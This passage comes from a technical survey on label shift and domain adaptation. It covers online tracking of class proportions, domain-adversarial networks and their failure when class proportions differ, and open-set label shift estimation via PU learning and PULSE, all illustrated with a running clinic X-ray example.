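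*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* had already bounded dynamic regret in these terms, but its method retrains the classifier by gradient descent and requires a loss that is convex in the classifier's parameters. This rules out decision trees and seldom holds for neural networks. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, avoid this requirement by correcting the classifier's outputs instead of retraining it. If the loss changes by at most G for each unit of error in the proportions, then the dynamic regret is at most G Σ‖q̂ₜ − qₜ‖, so the clinic only has to track the proportions well.

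Tracking a changing quantity from noisy observations is a standard problem called online regression. The observations here are the single-patient estimates C⁻¹f(xₜ), where f(xₜ) is the list of predicted probabilities and C now holds the average predictions within each true class. The main algorithm, FLH-FTL, keeps many running averages that started at different times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. The long averages get the most weight while the disease rate is stable, and more recently started ones get the most after a jump, so the clinic doesn't have to choose a window length.

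Such algorithms keep the total squared error to the order of T^(1/3) V^(2/3) without knowing V in advance. The sum of the unsquared errors is at most the square root of T times this, which is T^(2/3) V^(1/3). With k classes and σ for the smallest singular value of C, Baby and colleagues obtain an expected dynamic regret of at most

k^(1/6) T^(2/3) V^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) + √(kT)/σ

up to constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on T and V in the worst case. Dividing the first term by T gives an average excess loss of order (V/T)^(1/3), the same cube root as for the windows. If the clinic has the same seasons every year, V grows in proportion to T, so this bound on the average does not shrink however long the clinic waits. Forecasting could help, since any valid regression method fits into the scheme, including a time-series model that might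 learn the seasons.

The guarantee covers average loss over the whole period, not performance at any one moment. Suppose the disease rate jumps from 20% to 50% and the clinic treats 300 more patients before it abandons the stricter classifier. The delay causes about six extra errors, which barely change the average over a year's 36,500 patients. But the clinic gets that net figure by missing 18 more cases and raising 12 fewer false alarms, and all 18 missed cases fall in the three days when the disease is spreading.

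Low regret also does not imply low error, because regret is measured against the same classifier, which may be badly calibrated. The theory further assumes that the clinic knows C exactly. Baby and colleagues justify this by limiting T to the order of √N, where N is the number of labelled source examples. If the constant were 1, a run of 1,000 steps would need a million labelled examples, far more than their experiments used. They say they make the assumption mainly to simplify the presentation.

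Those experiments had 1,000 steps, with ten unlabelled examples at each step. The table gives the percentage of errors when the class mix changed at random moments and when it followed a sine wave. ATLAS is one of the methods from *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*.

| Method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, sine | Clothing, random | Clothing, sine | Papers, random | Papers, sine |
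|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 23 | 19 |
| Follow The History | 11 | 11 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 20 | 14 |
| Fixed window | 11 | 11 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 20 | 14 |
| ATLAS | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 21 | 16 |
| FLH-FTL | 10 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 19 | 14 |
| True proportions | 5.4 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 5.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from adapting at all, not from the choice of method. FLH-FTL improves on the average of the whole past by about a point under random changes and only barely under the sine wave. It improves the estimated proportions more, cutting their squared error from 0.27 to 0.17 for random changes on CIFAR-10. Knowing the true proportions would still roughly halve the remaining errors.

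The rankings also depend on the set-up. Gradient descent on the class weights, the default that Wu and colleagues recommended, did no better than an unadapted classifier when class proportions changed at random on CIFAR-10. Baby and colleagues deliberately set aside less labelled data for adaptation than earlier studies had. With more labelled data, the competing methods improved, while FLH-FTL performed about the same. FLH-FTL's advantage is therefore clearest for a clinic with few labelled X-rays.

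When labels arrive after each prediction, Baby and colleagues prove a similar rate for a method that retrains on past examples, weighted to reflect the current class proportions. A variant that instead keeps training one model on class-balanced samples of past data did about as well and ran 5 to 15 times faster.

### A Bayesian estimator for streams

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapt the EM procedure behind MLLS to data that arrive one example at a time. They describe their uncertainty about the class proportions with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α(y) per class and behaves roughly like a count of patients already seen. For each new patient, the method corrects the predicted probabilities with the current proportions, combines the result with these counts to get new proportions, and then resets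 the counts to

α(y) = c · π(y) / max π, where π holds the new proportions and c is a constant

With c = 1,000 and proportions of 20% and 80%, the counts are 250 and 1,000, so one new patient changes the estimate very little. Choosing c therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a window. A small c makes the estimate respond quickly, but Hu and Barria show that it also makes the formula for α less accurate, so the estimated proportions drift away from the true ones.

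The experiments used networks trained on data with very uneven class sizes and measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and estimated proportions. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the online method's error was 0.224 under the most uneven test mix, compared with 0.351 for BBSE and 0.180 for the batch version of the same method. On CIFAR-100 with milder imbalance in training, the online method did worse than BBSE (0.082 against 0.069). The online method makes a single pass and stores no past data, which is useful on a small device, and it loses little accuracy in these tests.

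These results provide little evidence about changing proportions, though, because every test stream had one fixed class mix. "Dynamic" in the title refers to the parameters α. The estimates took about 1,500 to 2,000 steps to settle on CIFAR-100 and over 10,000 on ImageNet, and a disease rate could change considerably over that many patients. Hu and Barria compare the method only with batch estimators, not with FLH-FTL, and give no regret bound.

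### Streams in which class features also drift

All these trackers rely on a fixed confusion matrix. If an ageing X-ray machine slowly raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 17%, the estimated disease rate climbs from 20% to 28% even though the true rate hasn't changed. Averaging over a longer period doesn't remove this error, and the regret bound no longer applies. *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (2024) loosens the assumption by requiring only that some representation of the input keep its distribution within each class, and updates the classifier's features during deployment. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists extending its estimator to streams and to changing class features as future work.

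*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents SCALAR, a method meant to keep a classifier usable without estimating the class proportions. It is designed for networks that keep training on their own predictions after deployment. Such a network can reinforce its early mistakes until it predicts only a few classes. SCALAR rescales recent predictions towards a chosen class mix, by default an equal one, before the network learns from them.

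They tested it on ImageNet images with successive corruptions, such as noise and blur. In each, 50 of the 1,000 classes made up 84% of the images, and the dominant classes changed with each corruption. With fast adaptation, the network without SCALAR collapsed in two of three runs and had an average error of 86.8%, compared with 48.1% with SCALAR. Supplying the true class mix reduced the error only a little further, to 46.1%. With slow adaptation, balancing towards an equal mix raised the error slightly, from 47.5% to 49.1%. Amar and Lindenbaum state that SCALAR is not meant to recover the class proportions, so a clinic could not use it to track the disease rate.

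*Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (2026) considers streams in which the class proportions, the features of each class or the probability of each class given an input may change. Its nearest-neighbour classifier adjusts the class proportions it uses while in operation, which directly addresses only changes in those proportions.

If true labels arrive eventually, the clinic can tell the two kinds of drift apart. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) splits a change in overall performance into the parts due to performance within classes and to class proportions. Suppose the disease rate falls from 50% to 20% while the share of diseased patients that the classifier recognises falls from 80% to 70%. Accuracy rises from 85% to 86%, which hides the classifier's poorer recognition of disease. In the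 split, the new proportions add 4.5 points and the poorer recognition subtracts 3.5.

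## Why matching feature distributions fails when class proportions differ

If the clinic replaces its X-ray machine and none of the old images resemble the new ones, reweighting the old images doesn't help. A popular alternative is to train a network whose internal features have the same distribution for both machines. This can work well when the class proportions are the same in both sets of images, but when they differ, matching the feature distributions perfectly forces the classifier to make errors.

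### Domain-adversarial training

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and predicts the class from them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide the network into a feature extractor and a label predictor, and add a domain classifier that predicts from the features whether an image came from the source or the target. They train the extractor and the label predictor to classify the labelled source images. They also train the domain classifier to separate source from target, and the extractor to make that separation as hard as possible. The objective is

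E = label loss on source − γ · (domain loss on source + domain loss on target)

where each loss is an average and γ sets how much the match matters. The extractor and the label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it.

The only unusual component is a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so as the domain classifier improves, the extractor is updated to make the classifier's task harder. Ganin and colleagues call the full model a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

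In one demonstration, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one per class, with 150 points each. The target data formed a similar pair rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while DANN classified them all correctly. Each class made up half of both sets, so the demonstration did not test the effect of changing class proportions.

*Conditional* domain-adversarial networks (CDANN or CDAN) give the domain classifier the network's predictions as well as its features. With two classes, the domain classifier receives the features twice, once multiplied by the predicted probability of disease and once by that of health. It can therefore compare source and target patients who have the same predicted diagnosis. In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), the method raised average accuracy on a standard set of office photographs from 74.3%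 with DANN to 77.0%. Researchers still use it, for example on sound recordings from different devices in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026).

### The term that training leaves out

The motivation for DANN was a theorem from *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published in 2007. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it gives

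target error ≤ source error + D + λ*

Here D measures how well a chosen family of classifiers can separate source inputs from target inputs. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. DANN reduces the source error and D.

Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that the target error can be low only if λ* is low, but they conclude that a classifier with low source error will do well on the target once the features make the two domains indistinguishable. Their objective omits λ*, which depends on the target labels. λ* is constant when the inputs are fixed, but DANN applies the theorem to features that change during training, and λ* changes with them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that people have used this theorem and its successors to justify a family of such algorithms.

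*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which matching feature distributions fails badly. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 1.5. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors on either domain, so λ* is 0.

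If the extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1, and no domain classifier can separate them. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1, and λ* rises from 0 to 1. The class proportions are equal in this example, so the failure comes entirely from matching source points with target points of the opposite class.

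### A minimum error

Different class proportions make some error unavoidable, even if the extractor matches the points as well as possible. The proof takes a few lines. If the features have the same distribution in source and target, any classifier that uses only those features flags the same share r of patients in both. A flag rate can differ from the true disease rate only because of errors, so the difference is at most the error rate. In the running example, half the source patients and 20% of the target patients are diseased, which gives

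|0.5 − r| ≤ source error

|r − 0.2| ≤ target error

Adding the two lines gives source error + target error ≥ 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, whatever r is. A classifier that is perfect on the source flags half the target patients, so it is wrong about at least 30% of them. With more than two classes, the same argument gives a lower bound on the summed errors of half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions.

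Without any adaptation, the clinic's original classifier has error rates of 15% in the source and 12% in the target, which sum to 27%. This sum is lower than the best possible classifier could achieve on perfectly matched features.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, by Wu, Winston, Kaushik and Lipton, proves the case in which the source error is zero. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers imperfect matches:

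source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(classes) − d(features))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound applies when the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do. It is loose, giving only about 0.04 for perfectly matched features in the running example, compared with 0.3 from the direct argument. Both arguments imply that a classifier with low error on both populations needs features that differ between them. Zhao and colleagues also show that using separate extractors for source and target does not avoid the bound. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to CDANN. CDANN gives the domain classifier the predictions too, but this does not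 help, because a perfect match then requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both populations.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs drawn from three collections of digit images with different class proportions. Accuracy on the target data rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, which predicts that matching the feature distributions more closely will eventually do harm. But the collections also differ in appearance, so the declines can't be attributed to class proportions alone.

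### Asymmetrically relaxed alignment

Wu, Winston and colleagues ask how much matching is really necessary. Write p(z) and q(z) for the distributions of the features z in source and target. They split the increase in error from source to target into two parts. One part arises because patients with the same features may have different diagnoses in the two domains. The other arises because some features become more common, and it is at most

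(max q(z)/p(z) − 1) × source error

If the source error is zero, this part is zero for any finite ratio, so q(z) and p(z) need not be equal. It is enough that

q(z)/p(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

No kind of feature may be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source, but it may be much rarer, which makes the criterion asymmetric. Setting β = 0 requires the two feature distributions to match exactly.

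In the running example, the share of healthy patients rises from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6. A network that separates the classes perfectly in both populations therefore needs β of at least 0.6. In general, 1 + β must be at least the largest importance weight, which the clinic doesn't know in advance. Setting β too low forces errors, but the guarantee weakens if it is too high. Wu, Winston and colleagues found no clear pattern among values that were large enough and suggest 2 or 4 without better information.

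Wu, Winston and colleagues build the criterion into DANN in several ways. The simplest is to sort each batch of source examples by the domain classifier's score for how closely they resemble target examples, and to match only the top 1/(1 + β) to the target. With β = 0.6, this keeps 62.5% of the source patients. If those are all the healthy patients and a quarter of the diseased ones, 20% of the patients kept are diseased, as in the target. The researchers say they cannot justify this shortcut in theory for small batches, but it worked well in their experiments.

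### When the relaxed criterion bounds the error

The density limit does not stop the extractor from giving diseased target patients the features of healthy source patients. To rule this out, Wu, Winston and colleagues need conditions on both the network and the data. The conditions on the network do not involve target labels:

- A small change to an image causes only a small change in its features, at most L times as large.
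- The density limit holds for all but a share δ₁ of target patients.
- All but a share δ₂ of source patients belong to two groups, one diseased and one healthy, whose features are at least a distance Δ apart.

The condition on the data is that the target connects to the source. For all but a share δ₃ of target patients, there must be a chain of images that leads to a source patient with the same diagnosis, in steps smaller than Δ/L. Each step then changes the features by less than Δ, so the chain cannot cross the gap between the two groups. The target patient must end up in the same group as the source patient at the other end. The theorem is

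target error ≤ (1 + β) · source error + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃

Suppose β is 0.6, the source error is 2%, δ₁ and δ₂ are both 1%, and 5% of target patients have no chain. The target error is then at most 3.2% + 3% + 3.2% + 5% = 14.4%.

Wu, Winston and colleagues give the example of a source with small and medium cats and dogs and a target with medium and large ones, linked by the medium animals. An X-ray machine that ages slowly might produce such intermediate images. If a new machine's images looked nothing like the old ones, there would be no link, and the theorem would give no useful limit. This is a serious restriction, because completely different images were a main reason for matching features. The paper leaves that case to future work.

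### Tests of relaxed alignment

In 2019 Wu, Winston and colleagues first tested the criterion on artificial data. Each class made up half the source, but the target was split 10/90. A source-only classifier classified 89.4% of target examples correctly, and DANN only 59.1%. DANN's result is just under 60%, the highest accuracy that the minimum-error argument allows for a classifier that is perfect on the source and uses perfectly matched features. The sorting method reached 99.9% with every β they tried. The accuracy of some of the other versions varied by more than 40 percentage points between runs.

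They then used MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits, with all ten digits in the source and either five or ten in the target. The table gives target accuracy (%). Both relaxed versions use β = 4, and the one labelled "divergence" changes the domain classifier's loss instead of sorting examples.

| Method | MNIST to USPS, 0–4 | MNIST to USPS, 5–9 | MNIST to USPS, all | USPS to MNIST, 0–4 | USPS to MNIST, 5–9 | USPS to MNIST, all |
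|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 74.3 | 59.5 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 49.4 |
| DANN | 50.0 | 28.2 | 78.5 | 57.6 | 37.1 | 81.9 |
| Relaxed, sorting | 81.0 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 41.1 | 75.6 |
| Relaxed, divergence | 75.9 | 64.4 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 34.7 | 58.5 |

DANN helped considerably when all ten digits were present, but with five digits it was worse than no adaptation in three of four cases. The relaxed versions avoided most of this harm, but the divergence version lost most of DANN's benefit when USPS was the source and the proportions had not changed. In the hardest case, from USPS to the MNIST digits 5–9, every method in the table, including the relaxed versions, was wrong more than half the time.

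### Generalised label shift

Relaxed alignment allows for a change in class proportions without estimating it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the change and correct for it during training. They call their assumption generalised label shift, which requires the features, and not the images, to keep their distribution within each class:

q(z|y) = p(z|y) for every class y

If the new X-ray machine makes every image darker, label shift does not hold, but an extractor that ignores brightness could still satisfy generalised label shift. An extractor that gives every patient the same features also satisfies it, so the assumption is useful only if the source error is also low. Unlike an exact match of p(z) and q(z), generalised label shift allows a perfect classifier on both populations even when class proportions differ.

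Under this assumption, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the error rate on the worst source class. For the example's classifier the limit is 2 × 20% = 40%, and the actual sum is 27%. BBSE also remains valid, because the predictions depend on the image only through the features. When the assumption fails, Tachet des Combes and colleagues limit the difference between the two error rates to

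(sum of changes in class proportions) × (worst-class source error) + 2(k − 1)G

where k is the number of classes and G is the largest change in any rate at which one class is mistaken for another. In the running example the first part is 0.6 × 20% = 12 percentage points. If the new machine raised the false-alarm rate by 7 points, the second part would add 14 more. The clinic can estimate the worst-class error from source labels but cannot measure G without target labels.

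If generalised label shift holds, the target features must match the source features reweighted by class, as in the equation that BBSE and MLLS share. IW-DANN (importance-weighted DANN) trains the extractor to achieve this match. All weights start at 1. In each pass through the data, IW-DANN multiplies each source example's domain loss by the weight of its class and gives all classes equal total weight in the label loss. It also records the average predictions needed for a confusion matrix. At the end of the pass, it finds the valid weights that best fit BBSE's equation μ = Cw and moves the current weights halfway towards them. In the running example, the correct weights of 0.4 and 1.6 make 20% of the reweighted source diseased, so the domain classifier can no longer use the difference in disease rates. IW-CDANN makes the same changes to CDANN.

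This procedure is circular because the weights are correct only if the features already satisfy generalised label shift, and learning such features requires correct weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the weights stop changing once the source error is zero and the match is perfect, but not that they stop at the true values. In their experiments, the estimates improved during training but did not fully converge to the true values. The method also measures the confusion matrix on the training data, a practice Lipton and colleagues had avoided because it introduces bias.

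The reported gains were large when class proportions differed a lot. On 100 digit tasks with randomly chosen classes, IW-DANN beat DANN every time, by 6.6 percentage points on average, and IW-CDANN beat CDANN on 94 tasks, by 2.3 points on average. The table gives accuracy (%) on digits and on VisDA, a benchmark with synthetic source images and real target images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created a larger shift by keeping only 30% of the source examples from half the classes.

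| Method | Digits | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 52.9 |
| IW-DANN | 92.5 | 60.2 |
| IW-DANN, true weights | 94.5 | 62.1 |
| CDANN | 88.2 | 60.2 |
| IW-CDANN | 93.2 | 65.8 |
| IW-CDANN, true weights | 94.8 | 66.9 |

The estimated weights gave most of the improvement that the true weights would have given. For DANN on the digits, nearly all the gain came from reweighting the domain loss. On the original datasets, whose classes were fairly balanced, IW-DANN gained about 1 to 3 points and IW-CDANN gained at most about 1 point.

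These figures are probably optimistic for a clinic, because each is the best target accuracy reached at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, which gets worse as training continues. But the clinic would need target labels to know when to stop training. *RLSbench* tested these methods without such labels and found that IW-CDANN often failed to beat a source-only classifier.

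### Why unlabelled data cannot confirm the match

Generalised label shift concerns the features of diseased and healthy target patients separately, but the clinic doesn't know which target patients are diseased. It can check only whether the target features as a whole match the reweighted source features. Suppose the network gives feature A to every diseased source patient and feature B to every healthy one. After deployment, it gives A to 20% of patients and B to 80%. The estimated weights are 0.4 for diseased patients and 1.6 for healthy ones, and the reweighted source features match the target features exactly.

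If the patients with A are the diseased ones, the classifier makes no errors on the target. But the 20% with A could all be healthy, with every diseased patient among those with B. The classifier would then be wrong about 40% of patients, although the clinic would see the same data. The match doesn't confirm the disease rate either, because the procedure fits the weights to the target. If the network gave A to 35% of target patients, the weights would be 0.7 and 1.3, the match would again be exact, and the clinic would infer a disease rate of 35%. Such mistakes are easier to notice when features have more than two values, but training also pushes the extractor to remove any mismatch that the domain classifier finds.

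Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a match implies generalised label shift under further conditions, but these also involve target labels. One condition is that the features form separate clusters, each containing a single class in both source and target. Another result limits how much the features within any class can differ between source and target. For an exact match and zero source error, the limit is the target error divided by the proportion of the rarest target class. In the running example, a target error of 2% would limit the difference to 10%, on a scale where 100% means no overlap. The clinic would have to know that the classifier works on the target before concluding that the features match within each class.

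The chains in the theorem for relaxed alignment raise the same problem, because they must connect patients with the same diagnosis. Wu, Winston and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, every published domain-adversarial method can learn a wrong alignment that satisfies its objective, and that how to guarantee the right one remains an open question. A few target labels can still reveal a large error. In the example with features A and B, a classifier with a 40% error rate would have only a 0.6% chance of classifying ten randomly chosen target patients all correctly.

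## When a new class appears after deployment

All the estimators so far assume that every target patient belongs to a class that occurs in the source. Suppose instead that 10% of patients after deployment have a disease that did not exist when the clinic collected its training data. Another 18% have the familiar pneumonia and 72% are healthy, so pneumonia still accounts for a fifth of everyone without the new disease. The classifier flags 90% of the patients with the new disease, which makes its overall flag rate

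0.18 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.306

BBSE converts this into a pneumonia rate of (0.306 − 0.10)/0.70, or about 29% instead of 18%, because it assumes every patient either has pneumonia or is healthy. If the classifier flagged only 10% of patients in the new class, the pneumonia estimate would be right, but BBSE would count all of those patients as healthy. Both results are plausible, so the clinic gets no warning in either case. MLLS has the same weakness, because its estimated proportions must also add up to 1 over the known classes.

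Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, give the arrival of COVID-19 as an example of a new class. They want to estimate the share of every class in the target data, including the new one, and to train a classifier that recognises the new class. Their method builds on an older problem in which only one class is known.

### Learning from one known class

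PU learning means learning from labelled examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture that contains more of them. A hospital might have X-rays of confirmed pneumonia patients and a large archive that nobody has labelled. If pneumonia makes up a share α of the archive, the archive X-rays have the distribution

u(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) n(x)

where p describes pneumonia X-rays and n describes all the others. The hospital can learn about u and p from its data. It wants to find α and to train a classifier that separates pneumonia from everything else.

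Since n(x) cannot be negative, the ratio u(x)/p(x) is at least α for every kind of X-ray, and it equals α for any kind that only pneumonia produces. If such a kind exists, the smallest ratio equals α. Suppose 30% of pneumonia X-rays show a pattern that nothing else produces, and 6% of the X-rays in the archive show it. Pneumonia then makes up 0.06/0.30 = 20% of the archive. If another disease sometimes produces the same pattern, this estimate is too high.

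No two real X-rays are identical, so the hospital cannot compute the ratio image by image. Best Bin Estimation (BBE), which Garg, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), uses a classifier's scores instead. The hospital trains a classifier to distinguish labelled positives from archive images, then runs it on held-out images of both kinds. For any threshold c, it divides the share of archive images that score at least c by the share of labelled positives that do. This works if almost all the images in some top range of scores are positive.

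A high threshold leaves few images to count, while a low one lets in other diseases. BBE therefore picks the threshold that minimises the ratio plus an allowance for sampling error:

û(c)/p̂(c) + [(1 + γ)/p̂(c)] · [√(log(4/δ)/2m) + √(log(4/δ)/2n)]

Here û(c) and p̂(c) are the measured shares of the archive and of the positives, m and n are the numbers of images in each, and δ and γ are constants (0.1 and 0.01 in the 2022 paper). The table shows three thresholds in an invented case with 5,000 images in each set and a true α of 90%.

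| Positives above threshold | Archive above threshold | Ratio | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 0.900 | 0.388 | 1.288 |
| 60% | 54.3% | 0.905 | 0.065 | 0.970 |
| 95% | 90.0% | 0.947 | 0.041 | 0.988 |

Of these, BBE would choose the middle threshold and estimate α at 90.5%. The estimate is slightly high because a few other images also score above the threshold.

Training the classifier is a separate problem. The simplest approach treats the whole archive as negative, but a large neural network can memorise the pneumonia patients in the archive and label them negative with high confidence. An older remedy subtracts the expected contribution of those patients from the loss. The corrected loss is right on average for a fixed classifier, but the correction fails when a network is flexible enough to memorise its training data.

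Conditional Value Ignoring Risk (CVIR), from the same 2021 paper, leaves out the archive images that are probably positive. In each pass through the data, it ranks the archive images by how large the loss would be if each were negative, and discards the share α with the largest losses. With 5,000 archive images and α at 90%, it discards the 4,500 that look most like pneumonia and uses the other 500 as negatives. The hospital then re-estimates α with BBE and repeats the process. The hospital has to begin with some ordinary training against the whole archive, because the first estimates of α are often close to 1, which would make CVIR discard nearly everything.

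Garg and colleagues prove that CVIR finds the best linear classifier in a simple case with unlimited data, a known α and two bell-shaped classes with a gap between them. They suggest that it also works in larger models because a network tends to classify the positives in the archive correctly early in training and memorises them as negatives only later. Discarding them early removes examples the network would otherwise memorise.

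### Conditions for a unique answer

Open set label shift (OSLS) extends PU learning to any number of known classes. Every known class must occur in the source and have the same feature distribution in the target, p(x|y) = q(x|y), but the proportions of the known classes may change arbitrarily. The target may also contain one new class. If it doesn't, the problem is ordinary label shift.

Without further conditions, even unlimited data cannot determine the class proportions. The clinic's target has 18% pneumonia, 72% healthy and 10% new patients, but the same X-rays would also fit 9%, 36% and 55%. The second set of proportions counts half of the pneumonia and healthy patients in the new class, whose X-rays are then a mixture of all three groups. The label shift assumption allows this because it does not restrict what the new class looks like.

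If the clinic knew the class proportions, it could subtract the known classes from the target to find the new class's distribution, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every class for each X-ray. Garg and colleagues show that, when every class has a positive share of the target, the proportions can be determined only if a condition they call weak positivity holds. There must be a set of inputs that the new class never produces, and within that set no known class's distribution may be a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, the clinic could reassign a small share of patients between the new class and the known ones and still fit the data.

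Weak positivity is not sufficient, because the clinic doesn't know which inputs belong to the set. Garg and colleagues construct an example with five kinds of input and two known classes. The table shows how often each kind occurs in each known class, the target counts per thousand, and the number of new cases under two explanations of those counts.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Target count | New cases, explanation A | New cases, explanation B |
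|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 56% | 356 | 68 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 207 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 90 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 10% | 4% | 42 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 305 | 305 | 305 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 400 | 310 |

In explanation A, the new class never produces inputs 3 and 4. The counts of those inputs then imply 300 cases of each known class, which leaves 400 new ones. In explanation B, the new class never produces inputs 1 and 2, and the known classes have 190 and 500 cases. Both explanations satisfy weak positivity and match every target count exactly, so more data would not help choose between them.

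In other examples only one explanation survives. With a finite number of input kinds, one can check this by trying every possible set, but the number of sets grows exponentially. Garg and colleagues therefore give two stronger conditions, each of which is enough by itself:

- **Strong positivity:** for every known class, some inputs come only from that class, and neither the other known classes nor the new class produces them.
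- **Separability:** the new class never produces an input that a known class can produce, and no known class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others.

Under strong positivity, the clinic can find each known class's share from inputs that only that class produces, using the smallest ratio as in PU learning. Under separability, it can set aside every X-ray of a kind absent from the source and solve for the known classes' shares from the rest. The equations resemble BBSE's, except that these shares need not add up to 1.

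We can illustrate strong positivity by dividing the clear and dense X-rays of the running example into finer categories. The first three columns give the percentage breakdown of each group's X-rays, and the last column gives the resulting target.

| X-ray | Healthy | Pneumonia | New disease | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely clear | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Nearly clear | 20% | 20% | 10% | 19.0% |
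| Hazy | 8% | 12% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Dense in one lung | 0% | 50% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Dense in both lungs | 2% | 18% | 90% | 13.7% |

Only healthy patients have completely clear X-rays, so 50.4/70 = 72% of target patients are healthy. Only pneumonia patients have X-rays that are dense in one lung, so 9.0/50 = 18% have pneumonia. The remaining 10% have the new disease, even though it produces only kinds of X-ray that the clinic has seen before.

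The clinic cannot verify the condition, because it never sees the column for the new disease. If 5% of the new patients had clear X-rays, the estimate for healthy patients would rise to 72.7% and nothing would look wrong. Expert labels could at least confirm that a new disease exists. In this example, about two thirds of the patients with density in both lungs have it, so an expert who examined ten of them would almost certainly find a case.

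### From separate problems to PULSE

Strong positivity suggests the direct method of treating each known class in turn as positive and everything else in the target as negative. This turns OSLS into k separate PU problems. BBE estimates each known class's share, and the remainder is the new class's share. To classify an example, the clinic would run all k classifiers and call the example new if all of them rejected it.

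PU methods tend to overestimate the positive share, for the reason shown in the BBE example, and the errors add up over the classes. Suppose the clinic overestimates both of its known shares by a tenth, at 19.8% and 79.2%. That leaves only 1% for the new disease instead of 10%. With 80 known classes, overestimating each share by a quarter of a percentage point would add up to an error of 20 points.

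Garg and colleagues propose PULSE (Positive and Unlabeled learning post Label Shift Estimation) to avoid this. It uses the separate estimates only to compare the known classes with one another, and then solves a single PU problem for the new class:

1. Split the source and target data into training and held-out parts.
2. Train an ordinary classifier for the known classes on the labelled source.
3. For each known class, apply BBE to the probabilities that this classifier gives to the class. Divide the resulting shares by their sum, so that they describe only the known part of the target.
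4. Resample the source so that its classes have these proportions.
5. Treat the resampled source as the positives and the target as the unlabelled mixture. Alternate between BBE and CVIR to estimate the new class's share and to train a discriminator that separates known from new examples.
6. For each example, take the discriminator's probability that it is known and divide it among the known classes with the label-shift-corrected source classifier. The rest is the probability of the new class.

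Dividing by the sum removes any error that affects all the classes in the same proportion. In the example, 19.8% and 79.2% become exactly 20% and 80%. The resampled source then has 56% completely clear X-rays, 20% nearly clear, 8.8% hazy, 10% dense in one lung and 5.2% dense in both. The smallest ratio of target to source is 0.90, so the new disease makes up 10% of the target.

Skipping the resampling would give a badly wrong estimate here. In the original source, half the patients have pneumonia, so 25% of X-rays are dense in one lung. In the target, 9% are dense in one lung, and the ratio of these two percentages, 0.36, would imply that 64% of target patients have the new disease. BBSE cannot estimate the proportions needed for resampling, because that would first require knowing which target patients belong to the known classes.

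For a patient with density in both lungs, an accurate discriminator gives a 34% probability that the patient belongs to a known class. Among patients in the known classes with such X-rays, the corrected probability of pneumonia is 69%. The final classifier therefore assigns probabilities of about 24% to pneumonia, 11% to health and 66% to the new disease (the figures are rounded).

### Tests on seven datasets

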